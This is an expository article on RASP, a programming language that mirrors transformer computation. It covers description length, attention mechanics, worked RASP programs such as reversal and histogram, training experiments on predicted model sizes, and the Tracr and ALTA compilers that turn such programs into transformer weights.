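# RASP programs as a description language for transformers

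## What is a description language, and how does a transformer compute?

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021 as a readable way to write down computations that transformers can carry out. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than their training examples on just those tasks that have a short program in a version of RASP. Their proposal applies an old idea from the theory of computation, that a thing is simple if it has a short description, using a description language matched to how transformers compute.

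### Description length

Some sequences take far fewer symbols to describe than to write out. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. It can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length, roughly 72 per cent for that ratio.

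Kolmogorov complexity turns the intuition into a number. Fix a programming language U, and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The complexity of an object x in that language is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. It applies to functions as well as strings, and a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Tasks such as addition need this version, because one program has to handle every input. "Description length" is the broader term and applies to any language, weak or powerful.

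If the language is general-purpose, no algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x. Any program for x gives an upper bound on K_U(x), but proving that no shorter program exists is much harder and often impossible. Grünwald's practical remedy is to use a weaker language, in which we can always compute the length of the shortest description, and to accept that some regular sequences will no longer compress.

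The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen put forward in 1978, uses these lengths to choose between explanations of data. In its simplest form it selects the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data D with the hypothesis in hand. Suppose the data are 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Listing them with no rule at all costs 1,000 bits. A 20-bit rule that gets 50 of them wrong costs 20 bits plus about 280 to say which 50, so roughly 300. A 60-bit rule without errors costs 60, and the principle selects it. On tasks with exact answers, a program that reproduces every training example leaves no errors to encode, and the principle reduces to picking the shortest program that fits. Zhou and colleagues offer a "toy model" of transformer training with this shape, in which the programs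 are RASP programs.

All of these lengths depend on the language. The usual reply to that worry is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof takes a few lines. Write an interpreter for V in the language U, and let its length be a. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x and the result is a U-program for x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a. An interpreter in the other direction, of length b, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. The larger of a and b serves as c. In a remark from 1965 that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote, Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Against the text of *War and Peace*, a few hundred bits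 are nothing.

A few hundred bits is a lot compared with a ten-line program. Suppose c is 300 bits, and two tasks have shortest programs of 40 and 60 bits in U. The theorem allows the first task to need 340 bits in V and the second only a handful, which reverses their order. V is certain to rank two objects as U does only if their complexities in U differ by more than 2c, which here is 600 bits, ten times the length of the longer program. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call this a fundamental problem for short sequences. They point out that any given string has minimal complexity in some language, since a designer can always assign it a single instruction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that if two languages are fixed first, the difference per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, the languages can be chosen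 to make the difference any size.

Two tasks on a string of bits illustrate this. Parity asks whether the number of 1s is odd, and majority asks whether more than half the bits are 1s. In Python, parity is `sum(x)%2` and majority is `2*sum(x)>len(x)`, so parity is slightly simpler. C-RASP is a relative of RASP built on counting earlier positions and comparing the counts. Majority has a short program in C-RASP, but parity has none of any length, according to the survey *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026). This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which covers only general-purpose languages, and C-RASP is not one. One direction of the theorem's inequality still holds. Python can interpret C-RASP, so a task's shortest Python program is at most a constant longer than its shortest C-RASP program, but a task with a short Python program may have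 no C-RASP program at all.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, answer that the choice of language matters only for short sequences and matters less as data accumulate. That is a fair reply for predicting the next bit of one long stream, but it doesn't help much with tasks. A training set of short inputs can grow without limit and still never separate two programs that agree on every short input and disagree on longer ones. If simplicity determines which of the two a network learns, the result depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Zhou and colleagues accept this dependence and choose their language to fit how information flows inside a transformer, so whether they chose well depends on how a transformer computes.

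### One pass through a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or other symbols. In the notation of Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, position i starts out with the vector

z_i = we(x_i) + pe(i),

a list of numbers that adds a part for the token x_i to a part for the position itself. From then on the network keeps one running vector at each position, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A layer has two steps, attention and a feed-forward step.

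Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn each running vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of position j for position i is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights,

α_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik),

which are positive and sum to 1. Position i then receives Σ_j α_ij v_j, a weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero, so that position i draws only on positions 1 to i.

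If the values are the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and all the scores are equal, position 4 receives the plain average, 0.75. If position 2 scores 2 and the others score 0, the average moves towards the value at position 2, which is 0.

| Position | Value | Weight, all scores equal | Weight, position 2 scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
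| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Average received | | 0.75 | 0.289 |

If the score of position 2 rises to 10, its weight passes 0.999, which is close to looking up a single item. The lookup is never exact because softmax gives every visible position some weight, and the total weight on the other positions grows with the length of the input. If position 2 scored 10 and every other position scored 0, position 2 would hold only half the weight in a sequence of about 22,000 tokens. A lookup that works on short inputs can therefore become less precise on long ones, even though the network's parameters are the same.

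The feed-forward step works on each position separately, with the same learned weights everywhere:

ff(z) = W_2 · max(0, W_1 z + b_1) + b_2

This step moves no information between positions. In the first case of the table, position 4 holds the proportion 0.75 rather than the count 3, and the step can compare 0.75 with one half to answer the majority question for the four bits. Yang and colleagues note that hand-built transformers very commonly store counts as proportions.

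A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a twelve-layer network runs twelve rounds of attention and feed-forward computation whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. The total computation grows with the input because more positions attend to more positions, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. A single pass therefore has no direct counterpart to a loop whose number of iterations grows with the length of the input.

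A transformer generates text through a loop that runs outside the network. After the last layer, the network converts the final running vector into a probability for each possible next symbol. The surrounding software picks a symbol, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One pass therefore computes a next-token function, which maps the text so far to the next symbol. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks is to count from a to b, and its next-token function is short. It finds the latest start marker and reads a and b after it. If the last symbol is the prompt's closing mark, it outputs a. If the last symbol is b, it outputs the end marker. Otherwise, it outputs the last number plus one. Each pass performs one such step, however long the count. A scratchpad extends this method to harder tasks by having the model write out intermediate steps that later passes can read.

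### What a transformer can represent and what it learns

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. For example, a network trained on sums of ten-digit numbers might also add twenty-digit numbers correctly. Zhou and colleagues explain that this is possible in principle because, if we ignore position vectors, one setting of the weights defines a function on sequences of every length. The same matrices apply at each position, and attention averages over however many positions there are. If that function is correct at all lengths, a network that learns it from short inputs needs no further training to handle long ones.

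A task is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights solves it, and learnable if training on examples produces such a setting. Theorems about transformers mostly concern expressibility. Their proofs often construct the weights by hand, which leaves open whether training would produce them.

Parity shows that a transformer can fail to learn a function it is able to compute. Yang and colleagues describe how a transformer with suitable position vectors can recognize parity. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on strings of eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on those examples stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent across five runs, where guessing would give about 50. Eight bits have only 256 possible settings, and a single feed-forward layer could store the answer for every one once the bits are together at one position, so the failure is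 probably not due to a lack of capacity. Altabaa and colleagues likewise attribute it to optimization. Across the seven theories they compared, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. They attribute the incorrect "easy" predictions partly to solutions that exist in theory but that training may not find.

A training objective that favours short descriptions does not guarantee that training will find a simple solution. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, based a training objective for transformers on the minimum description length principle and constructed by hand a simple solution to an algorithmic task. The objective favoured that solution over others, and the solution generalized well, but standard training methods failed to find it when starting from random weights.

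### Position encodings

The position part of the input is important for length generalization. An average ignores order, so without position information, shuffling the tokens before the last one leaves a single layer's output at the last position unchanged. With a causal mask, deeper layers can recover some order, because early positions average over fewer tokens than late ones. Designers have added position information in several ways, which behave differently on inputs longer than those used in training.

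| Encoding | How position enters | Past the training lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | A separate trained vector for each position | No trained vector exists |
| Sinusoidal absolute | Fixed sine and cosine waves, added to the token vector | The formula still gives values, but unfamiliar ones |
| Relative, such as ALiBi | Scores change with the distance between two positions; ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to it | The same rule covers larger distances |
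| Rotary (RoPE) | Queries and keys rotate by an angle proportional to position, so scores depend on the offset | Familiar offsets behave as before; larger ones are new |
| None (NoPE) | Order enters only through the causal mask | The formula does not change |

The evidence on which positional encoding to prefer is mixed. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that, on a task that isolates selection by position, rotary encodings let a model apply a learned rule exactly at new lengths, while absolute encodings tie it to the training range. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026), however, describes rotary encodings as popular but poor at length generalization. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) notes that the literature on length generalization has often favoured no positional encoding, although many modern models use rotary ones.

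Altabaa and colleagues tried nine positional encodings at three model sizes, training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing on inputs up to size 256. No encoding worked on every task. Networks with sinusoidal encodings could fetch the item at a stated index within a bounded range. Networks with relative encodings could find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. Only networks without an encoding could check that brackets of one type balance at any depth of nesting, and they succeeded in only one of five runs, in one configuration.

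Zhou and colleagues used learned absolute position vectors in their main experiments. This looks like the least promising choice, since *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes such vectors as inherently undefined outside the training range. They got around this by placing several independent examples end to end in each training context, which trains the vectors for late positions even though no single example is long.

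## How does RASP write a transformer's computation as a program?

A RASP program is a series of definitions, each of which turns sequences into another sequence of the same length. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) built the language in *Thinking Like Transformers* by defining an operation for each part of a transformer. They wanted to give transformers an abstract counterpart, because none existed. Recurrent neural networks, which read one token after another, already had a natural one in finite automata, machines that step between a fixed set of states.

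RASP models the encoder form of the transformer, in which every position can attend to every other. To reproduce the causal mask of a text generator, a programmer has to write the program so that it never selects later positions.

### The operations

Every RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens`, which holds the input symbols, and `indices`, which holds their positions counted from 0. On the input "hey", they are [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. A sequence operator, or s-op, is any function from an input sequence to an output sequence of the same length. A RASP program builds new s-ops from existing ones.

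Elementwise operations apply arithmetic, comparisons or if-else expressions to each position separately. On the input "hey", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] and `tokens == "e"` gives [F, T, F].

Only select and aggregate move information between positions. `select(k, q, <)` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a selection matrix of true and false values. Row i belongs to the position that reads and column j to a position it might read, and the entry is true if k_j < q_i. `aggregate` then takes a selection matrix and a sequence of values v and averages the values that each row marks. If S_i is the set of positions marked in row i, position i receives

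(1/|S_i|) Σ_{j in S_i} v_j.

For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` marks the earlier positions. With `indices + 1` as the values, "hey" gives:

| Reading position | h (value 1) | e (value 2) | y (value 3) | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | F | F | F | 0 |
| e | T | F | F | 1 |
| y | T | T | F | 1.5 |

The 0 in the top row is the default for rows that mark nothing, and the programmer can change it. If a row marks exactly one position, aggregate returns that position's value without averaging, so a program can move letters as well as numbers. Programmers can also combine selection matrices entry by entry with `and`, `or` and `not`.

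Each operation stands for a part of the network:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | The token and position parts of the input vector |
| Elementwise operations | The feed-forward step |
| `select` | Attention scores, similar and high for marked pairs, strongly negative for the rest |
| `aggregate` | The weighted average of the values |

The match between RASP and real attention is close but not exact. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a real attention head must always attend to some position and cannot fall back on a default value, as RASP does when nothing is selected. Real attention scores are also continuous, while each entry in a selection matrix is either true or false.

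### Reversing a string

Reversal takes three lines if we write out the length of the input, which RASP otherwise supplies ready-made:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The selector in the top line compares 1 with 1 everywhere, so every row marks every position. On "hey" the values are [1, 0, 0]. Each position receives their average, 1/3, and inverting it gives the length, 3. Sending a 1 from every position to get the length as a sum would fail, because attention averages the values and the average of any number of 1s is 1. In later teaching slides, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss leads students to make this mistake before showing the inversion.

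With the length in hand, the queries `length - indices - 1` are [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 looks for the position whose index is 2, position 1 for index 1, and position 2 for index 0:

| Reading position | h | e | y | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | T | y |
| 1 | F | T | F | e |
| 2 | T | F | F | h |

The output is "yeh", and the same three lines reverse a string of any length.

### Recovering a count from an average

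The inversion that gives the length can count any set of positions. Suppose that a row marks w positions and that position 0 is not among them. Add position 0 to the row, let it send the value 1, and let every other position send 0. The row now averages w + 1 values that sum to 1, so the reading position receives

f = 1/(w + 1), which gives w = 1/f − 1.

The histogram task uses this to label each token with the number of times it occurs. It is easiest if the input begins with a special start token, written §, which nobody needs to count:

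```
same_or_0 = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
fraction  = aggregate(same_or_0, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
histogram = 1 / fraction - 1
```

On "§aba" the program runs as follows.

| Reading position | § | a | b | a | Fraction | Inverted, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| § | T | F | F | F | 1 | 0 |
| a | T | T | F | T | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | T | F | T | F | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | T | T | F | T | 1/3 | 2 |

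In a transformer, the fraction is the attention weight on the start token, which shrinks as the count grows. To distinguish a count of 1 from 2, the transformer must distinguish a weight of 1/2 from 1/3, but for counts of 99 and 100 the weights are 1/100 and 1/101, which differ by about 0.0001.

Without a start token, position 0 holds an ordinary letter that may need to be counted. On "aba", every row of `same_or_0` marks two positions, so the formula gives 1 everywhere. A second selection corrects this by checking, for each row, whether position 0 should be counted. It should be for both a's, so their counts increase by 1, but not for b, and the result is [2, 1, 2]. RASP provides this procedure as `selector_width`, which counts the marked positions in each row of any selection matrix.

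### Reading layers and heads off a program

Each aggregation needs an attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights. A layer can hold several heads, and two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. `tokens` and `indices` need no layers. An aggregation goes in a later layer than everything its selector and values depend on. An elementwise operation fits into the feed-forward step of the earliest layer in which its inputs are ready, so it never adds an attention layer.

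Under these rules, reversal takes two layers with one head each, because `flip` cannot be computed until `length` has been. The histogram takes one layer, with one head if there is a start token and two otherwise. The double histogram, which labels each token with the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as it does, takes two layers and three heads. In the first layer, one head counts each token's occurrences and another marks first occurrences. The head in the second layer counts the first occurrences whose tokens have the same count.

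These figures describe one program, and another program for the same task may need fewer layers. The teaching slides also include a program that computes the length by finding the position with no successor and broadcasting its index. This takes two layers instead of one, and reversal built on it would take three. So a RASP program gives an upper bound on the depth a task requires, just as any program for a string gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity.

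The dependency rules may also explain why the order of a network's parts matters. Before the first aggregation, each position has only its own token and index, so stacking elementwise operations there achieves little. Weiss and colleagues offer this as an after-the-fact explanation for Press, Smith and Levy's finding that language models did better with attention concentrated in the early layers and feed-forward steps in the later ones than with the reverse.

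### What RASP cannot express

RASP has no loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compare adding such loops to using a Universal Transformer, a variant that can apply the same block of layers repeatedly.

Whether a selection lets position i read position j also depends only on what those two positions already hold, because an attention score is the product of one query and one key. In bracket matching, which opening bracket a closing bracket belongs to depends on everything between them, so no single selection on the raw input can find it. The program has to compute summaries first. On "(())" it computes the nesting depth of each bracket, [1, 2, 2, 1], and then numbers the brackets at each depth in order of appearance, [1, 1, 2, 2]. A selection can then match the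 last bracket, number 2 at depth 1, with number 1 at depth 1. The full program also checks that the partners are of the same type and that no bracket closes too early, and it takes four layers.

Weiss and colleagues also describe a shorter program that would be possible if RASP had an operation `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the marked positions. The program could then match each closing bracket to the latest opening bracket at the same depth without the numbering step, and would need three layers. Real attention can do something like this because its scores are graded. Adding one primitive therefore changes both the program's length and its predicted depth. The invariance theorem does not rule out this dependence on the choice of language for short programs.

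### Do the predicted sizes hold in training?

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, first at the size each task's RASP program predicted and then at smaller sizes. Inputs had up to 100 tokens, and each training set had 50,000 examples. They trained four times for each task and size, with different learning-rate settings. Besides reversal and the histograms, the tasks were sorting, listing the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, and labelling every prefix of a bracket string as balanced, still completable or impossible to complete. The prediction for two bracket types assumes `select_best`. Accuracy is the percentage of output tokens that are correct.

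| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Best run | Average | Average, one layer fewer | Average, one layer fewer and twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram, start token | 1, 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Histogram, no start token | 1, 2 | 99.97 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
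| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.67 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.85 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 |

Transformers of the predicted size reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy on seven of the eight tasks. It is less clear whether they needed to be that large. Reversal is the most convincing case, because accuracy collapsed without the second layer and extra heads recovered little of the loss. On the double histogram, accuracy fell by almost 60 points with one layer fewer, but doubling the heads, which also doubled the size of the running vectors, recovered most of the loss, so depth was only part of the problem. Removing a head instead of a layer lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the double histogram and 8 points on the histogram without a start token. For brackets, removing a layer lowered accuracy by between one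 and three points. Even a collapse in accuracy shows only that training did not find a smaller solution, which might still exist. Because none of these inputs exceeded 100 tokens, the results have no direct bearing on length generalization.

Sorting is the clear exception. The two-layer RASP program counts how many tokens should come before each token, then moves the token to that position. One-layer networks did just as well. Their attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that they had learned a form of bucket sort. Because the alphabet had only 100 symbols, one uniform head can give every position the frequency of each symbol. The feed-forward step at the fifth position, for example, then outputs the symbol at which the running total, taken in sorted order, reaches five. In RASP, bucket sort would need a term for each of the 100 symbols, so its program is shallower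 than the two-layer sort but much longer. Since a one-layer network can't run the two-layer program, the result doesn't show which solution training would tend to produce if both were possible, but it does show that training can find a solution whose RASP program is long.

Weiss and colleagues also compared, by eye, the trained networks' attention patterns with their programs' selection matrices. Only the histogram with a start token matched fully. Reversal matched in part: the network's second layer reproduced `flip`, but its first layer favoured the last position, whereas the program reads all positions equally, so the network seems to have computed the length in another way. The other six tasks showed no match, even though the networks solved nearly all of them almost perfectly. High accuracy at the predicted size is therefore weak evidence that a network runs the predicted program. *Discovering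 Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, which Neuroexplicit published in 2026, takes the more direct approach of recovering programs from trained weights.

A closer study has since supported the histogram match. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová trained one-layer networks on the histogram task in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) and examined one that reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. The attention weight on its start token varied with the count, as in the RASP program, and the feed-forward step read the count from that weight.

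For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective for every difference between the network's attention weights and the program's selection matrices. The networks for the double histogram, sorting and most-frequent tasks all reached at least 99 per cent accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the programs. On the most-frequent task, accuracy rose from 95.99 per cent in the best run without the penalty to 99.9 per cent, although the networks trained with the penalty also ran for 250 epochs instead of 100. So transformers can represent these programs and gradient descent can find them with the penalty, but training without it usually led to a different solution.

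### What a program's length leaves out

A RASP programmer can use a difficult elementwise function as freely as a simple one. Weiss and colleagues leave these functions essentially unrestricted, reasoning that a feed-forward network can approximate practically any function if it has enough hidden units. A program's text and layer count don't show how many hidden units its functions need.

Parity is an example. The talk slides list it among the things RASP can compute, and a program is easy to write:

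```
ones   = length * aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if tokens == "1" else 0)
parity = ones % 2
```

For the input 1011, the average is 0.75, multiplying by the length gives 3, and the remainder after division by 2 is 1. The aggregation uses the same selector as `length`, so the program fits into one layer with one head. The parity program is no longer and no deeper than the one for reversal, but the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on eight-bit parity did little better than guessing.

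The `% 2` operation is hard for a transformer to compute on long inputs. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to n, the answer flips n times. When a feed-forward step with p hidden units is applied to a single changing number, its graph has at most p + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross the threshold between "even" and "odd" only once. The step therefore needs at least n − 1 hidden units for inputs of length n. A network that computes `% 2` with a single feed-forward step of fixed width can't be correct at every length, even though the two-line program is.

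Unrestricted elementwise functions can in principle perform almost all of a program's computation. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, studied transformers whose attention, like RASP's aggregate, averages equally over the positions it selects. They allowed numbers of unlimited precision and any internal function whose output is at most a constant factor longer than its input. Such transformers can recognize every formal language, because averaging can pack the entire input into one position, where a single function can look up the answer. In RASP, position i could send 2^i if its bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the average by the length then gives a number whose binary digits are the input bits. This packing fails with floating-point numbers, and Merrill and colleagues prove that the same architecture then recognizes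 only languages in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can decide using gates that count their inputs. For program length to measure how difficult a task is for a transformer, the language therefore has to limit what its elementwise operations can do and how large its numbers can grow. RASP-L, a later, restricted version of RASP, bounds its integers.

RASP also doesn't specify the width of the running vectors. Weiss and colleagues note that their bracket program works for any number of bracket types with the same layers and heads, but doesn't show how wide the vectors must be. The talk slides also leave open how large an attention head must be to carry out a comparison as simple as `select(indices, indices, <)`.

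Behrens and colleagues studied how large a transformer must be to compute the histogram, using sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. They prove that a network with a start token needs only one hidden unit if its token vectors have at least as many dimensions as the alphabet has symbols. Without a start token, a softmax network with a single head came close to full accuracy only when its vectors had more dimensions, and its hidden layer more units, than the alphabet had symbols. The RASP program uses a second head when there is no start token. These networks had only one head, and their feed-forward step made the comparison instead, with a hidden unit for each symbol. The histogram program is the same three lines whether the alphabet has 32 symbols or 32,000, but both of these constructions need vectors with more dimensions as the alphabet grows.

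## How does a compiler turn such a program into transformer weights?

A RASP program doesn't specify how wide a transformer's running vectors must be or how many hidden units its feed-forward steps need. A compiler has to set both, because it outputs a complete set of weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text. The architecture is standard except that it omits layer normalization, a rescaling of the running vectors that most real models apply. The compiler computes the weights directly from the program, without training. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to give interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes, networks whose workings they already know.

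### One program through Tracr

Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first converts the program into a graph, with an arrow from each operation to the operations that use its result. It then lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and a maximum input length in advance.

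The compiler next assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to every other variable's and fixed through all the layers. A categorical variable has one direction per possible value, so the token "a" is stored as a 1 in the direction for "a" and a 0 in the directions for the other tokens. A numerical variable has a single direction, and its value is stored as the magnitude along it. The compiled example has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the tokens, the positions and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

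The elementwise operation `is_x` becomes a lookup table in a feed-forward step that maps "x" to 1 and every other token to 0. For functions of a numerical variable, Tracr divides the variable's range into small intervals and stores an output for each interval.

The selection becomes a matrix M with a row for each possible query index and a column for each possible key index. An entry is 1 if the key index is at most the query index, and 0 otherwise. Each index is a vector with a single 1, so for a query index q and a key index k, the product qᵀMk equals the corresponding entry of M. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so that after softmax the selected positions share the weight equally and the rest get practically none. Attention must always read from some position, so Tracr also puts a start token before every input and, where a program needs a default, gives it a score of 50. Because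 50 is far below 100 and far above 0, a position reads the start token only if its row selects nothing else. Tracr then splits M into separate query and key matrices, and a value matrix copies the average of `is_x` into the direction for `frac_prevs`.

On the input "xacx", the model computes:

| Token | Index | `is_x` | Indices with score 100 | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
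| a | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| x | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Tracr then assigns the operations to layers. The program has only one aggregation, but the compiled model has two layers. The aggregation needs `is_x`, which the feed-forward step in the first layer computes, and attention comes before the feed-forward step within a layer, so the aggregation has to wait for the second layer. The attention in the first layer and the feed-forward step in the second do nothing. For larger programs, Tracr places operations using rules of thumb that always give a correct order but sometimes use more layers than necessary.

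The factor of 100 nearly removes the blurring that affects attention on long inputs. A position with a score of 100 would keep half the weight even if about 10^43 other positions had a score of 0. Although the three-line program is correct at every length, the weights Tracr compiles from it still work only up to a length the user chooses, because each position needs its own direction.

Tracr also rejects some legal RASP, in particular selections combined with `and`, `or` or `not`. For example, `or` causes trouble in the histogram program when the input has no start token. For the first letter of "aba", one selection marks both a's and the other marks position 0. Adding the two sets of scores gives position 0 a total of 2 and position 2 a total of 1. After multiplication by 100, softmax puts all the weight on position 0, but the program calls for an equal split. Lindner and colleagues prove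 that, outside special cases, no other choice of score matrix avoids the problem. A programmer can get round it by merging the variables involved into one variable whose values are pairs, but this can make the transformer much wider. With 100 symbols and 100 positions, the merged variable takes 10,000 directions. For counting, Tracr avoids this extra width by building in `selector_width`, which uses the start token and the inversion 1/f − 1.

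### Compressing a compiled model

Reserving directions for every variable in every layer wastes space, and trained networks pack their variables more tightly. Lindner and colleagues tested how far a compiled model can shrink. They froze all its weights and trained a single new matrix W, which translates between the original D dimensions and a smaller number d. Every layer reads from the smaller residual stream through W and writes back through it. The training objective was

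error in the output + Σ_i ‖h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x)‖²,

where h_i is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥ_i the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The second term rewards the compressed model for following the original computation layer by layer.

The example model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped with fewer than 6. At 8 dimensions, compression kept the direction for the token "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly in dimensions of their own. The direction for "x" and `is_x` partly overlapped because they record the same information. Compression removed the directions for a, b and c, since the task doesn't require telling these letters apart. It kept the position indices in superposition, meaning that they shared dimensions and their directions were no longer at right angles. Principal component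 analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones.

Compression changed the representations in a second model, compiled from a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The program counts how many tokens are no larger than each token, stores the result as a target position, and moves the token there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the target position. The compiled model gives each possible target its own direction, whereas the compressed model seems to store the target as one number along a single direction. Gradient descent made this change even though the objective penalized it and only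 W was trained. The network arguably still runs the same RASP program, since it computes a target and moves each token to it, but the compiler's labels no longer describe what the network stores, so a researcher can't treat them as the known answer.

### Rules and loops in ALTA

Tracr's lookup tables grow quickly when a function has several inputs. Suppose a feed-forward step has to recognize 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in its own variable. A table of every combination has 26^5 entries, nearly 12 million, although only 1,000 of them matter. ALTA, a language and compiler by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), replaces the table with a list of transition rules, and 1,000 rules are enough here.

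A transition rule says that if certain variables have certain values, one variable changes from its old value to a new one. ALTA's sequential program for parity shows how this works. Each position holds a parity bit and a mark that says whether the bit is final, and attention fetches both from the position to the left. One of the rules reads:

if own mark = 0, left mark = 1, left parity = 1 and own parity = 1, then own parity becomes 0.

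Each rule uses one hidden unit. The unit adds up its four conditions, each worth 1 if it holds, and subtracts 3. The result is 1 if all four hold and at most 0 otherwise, and the network clips negative values to 0. When the unit's value is 1, its output weights subtract 1 from the direction for "parity = 1" and add 1 to the direction for "parity = 0". The program needs seven such rules.

Each application of the rules finalizes one more position, so the rules have to be repeated. ALTA does this by giving every layer the same weights, and it can also compile to a Universal Transformer, which stops when the program's halting condition is met. On the bits 1, 0, 1, the first position starts with its final parity, 1. The first layer gives the second position parity 1, and the next layer gives the third position parity 0, which is the answer. In one version of the program, each position attends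 to its left neighbour by relative position, so the same weights are correct at any length, provided the network runs enough layers.

ALTA can also express the one-layer approach, which counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2. The two programs spend different resources:

| Parity program | Layers | Transition rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count, then remainder | 1 | Grows with the number of 1s; 31 for up to 20 |
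| Sequential, relative positions | Grows with the length | 7 |

A similar program with 884 rules adds two numbers of any size, using two more layers than the longer number has digits. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled model on numbers of up to 50 digits and found no errors.

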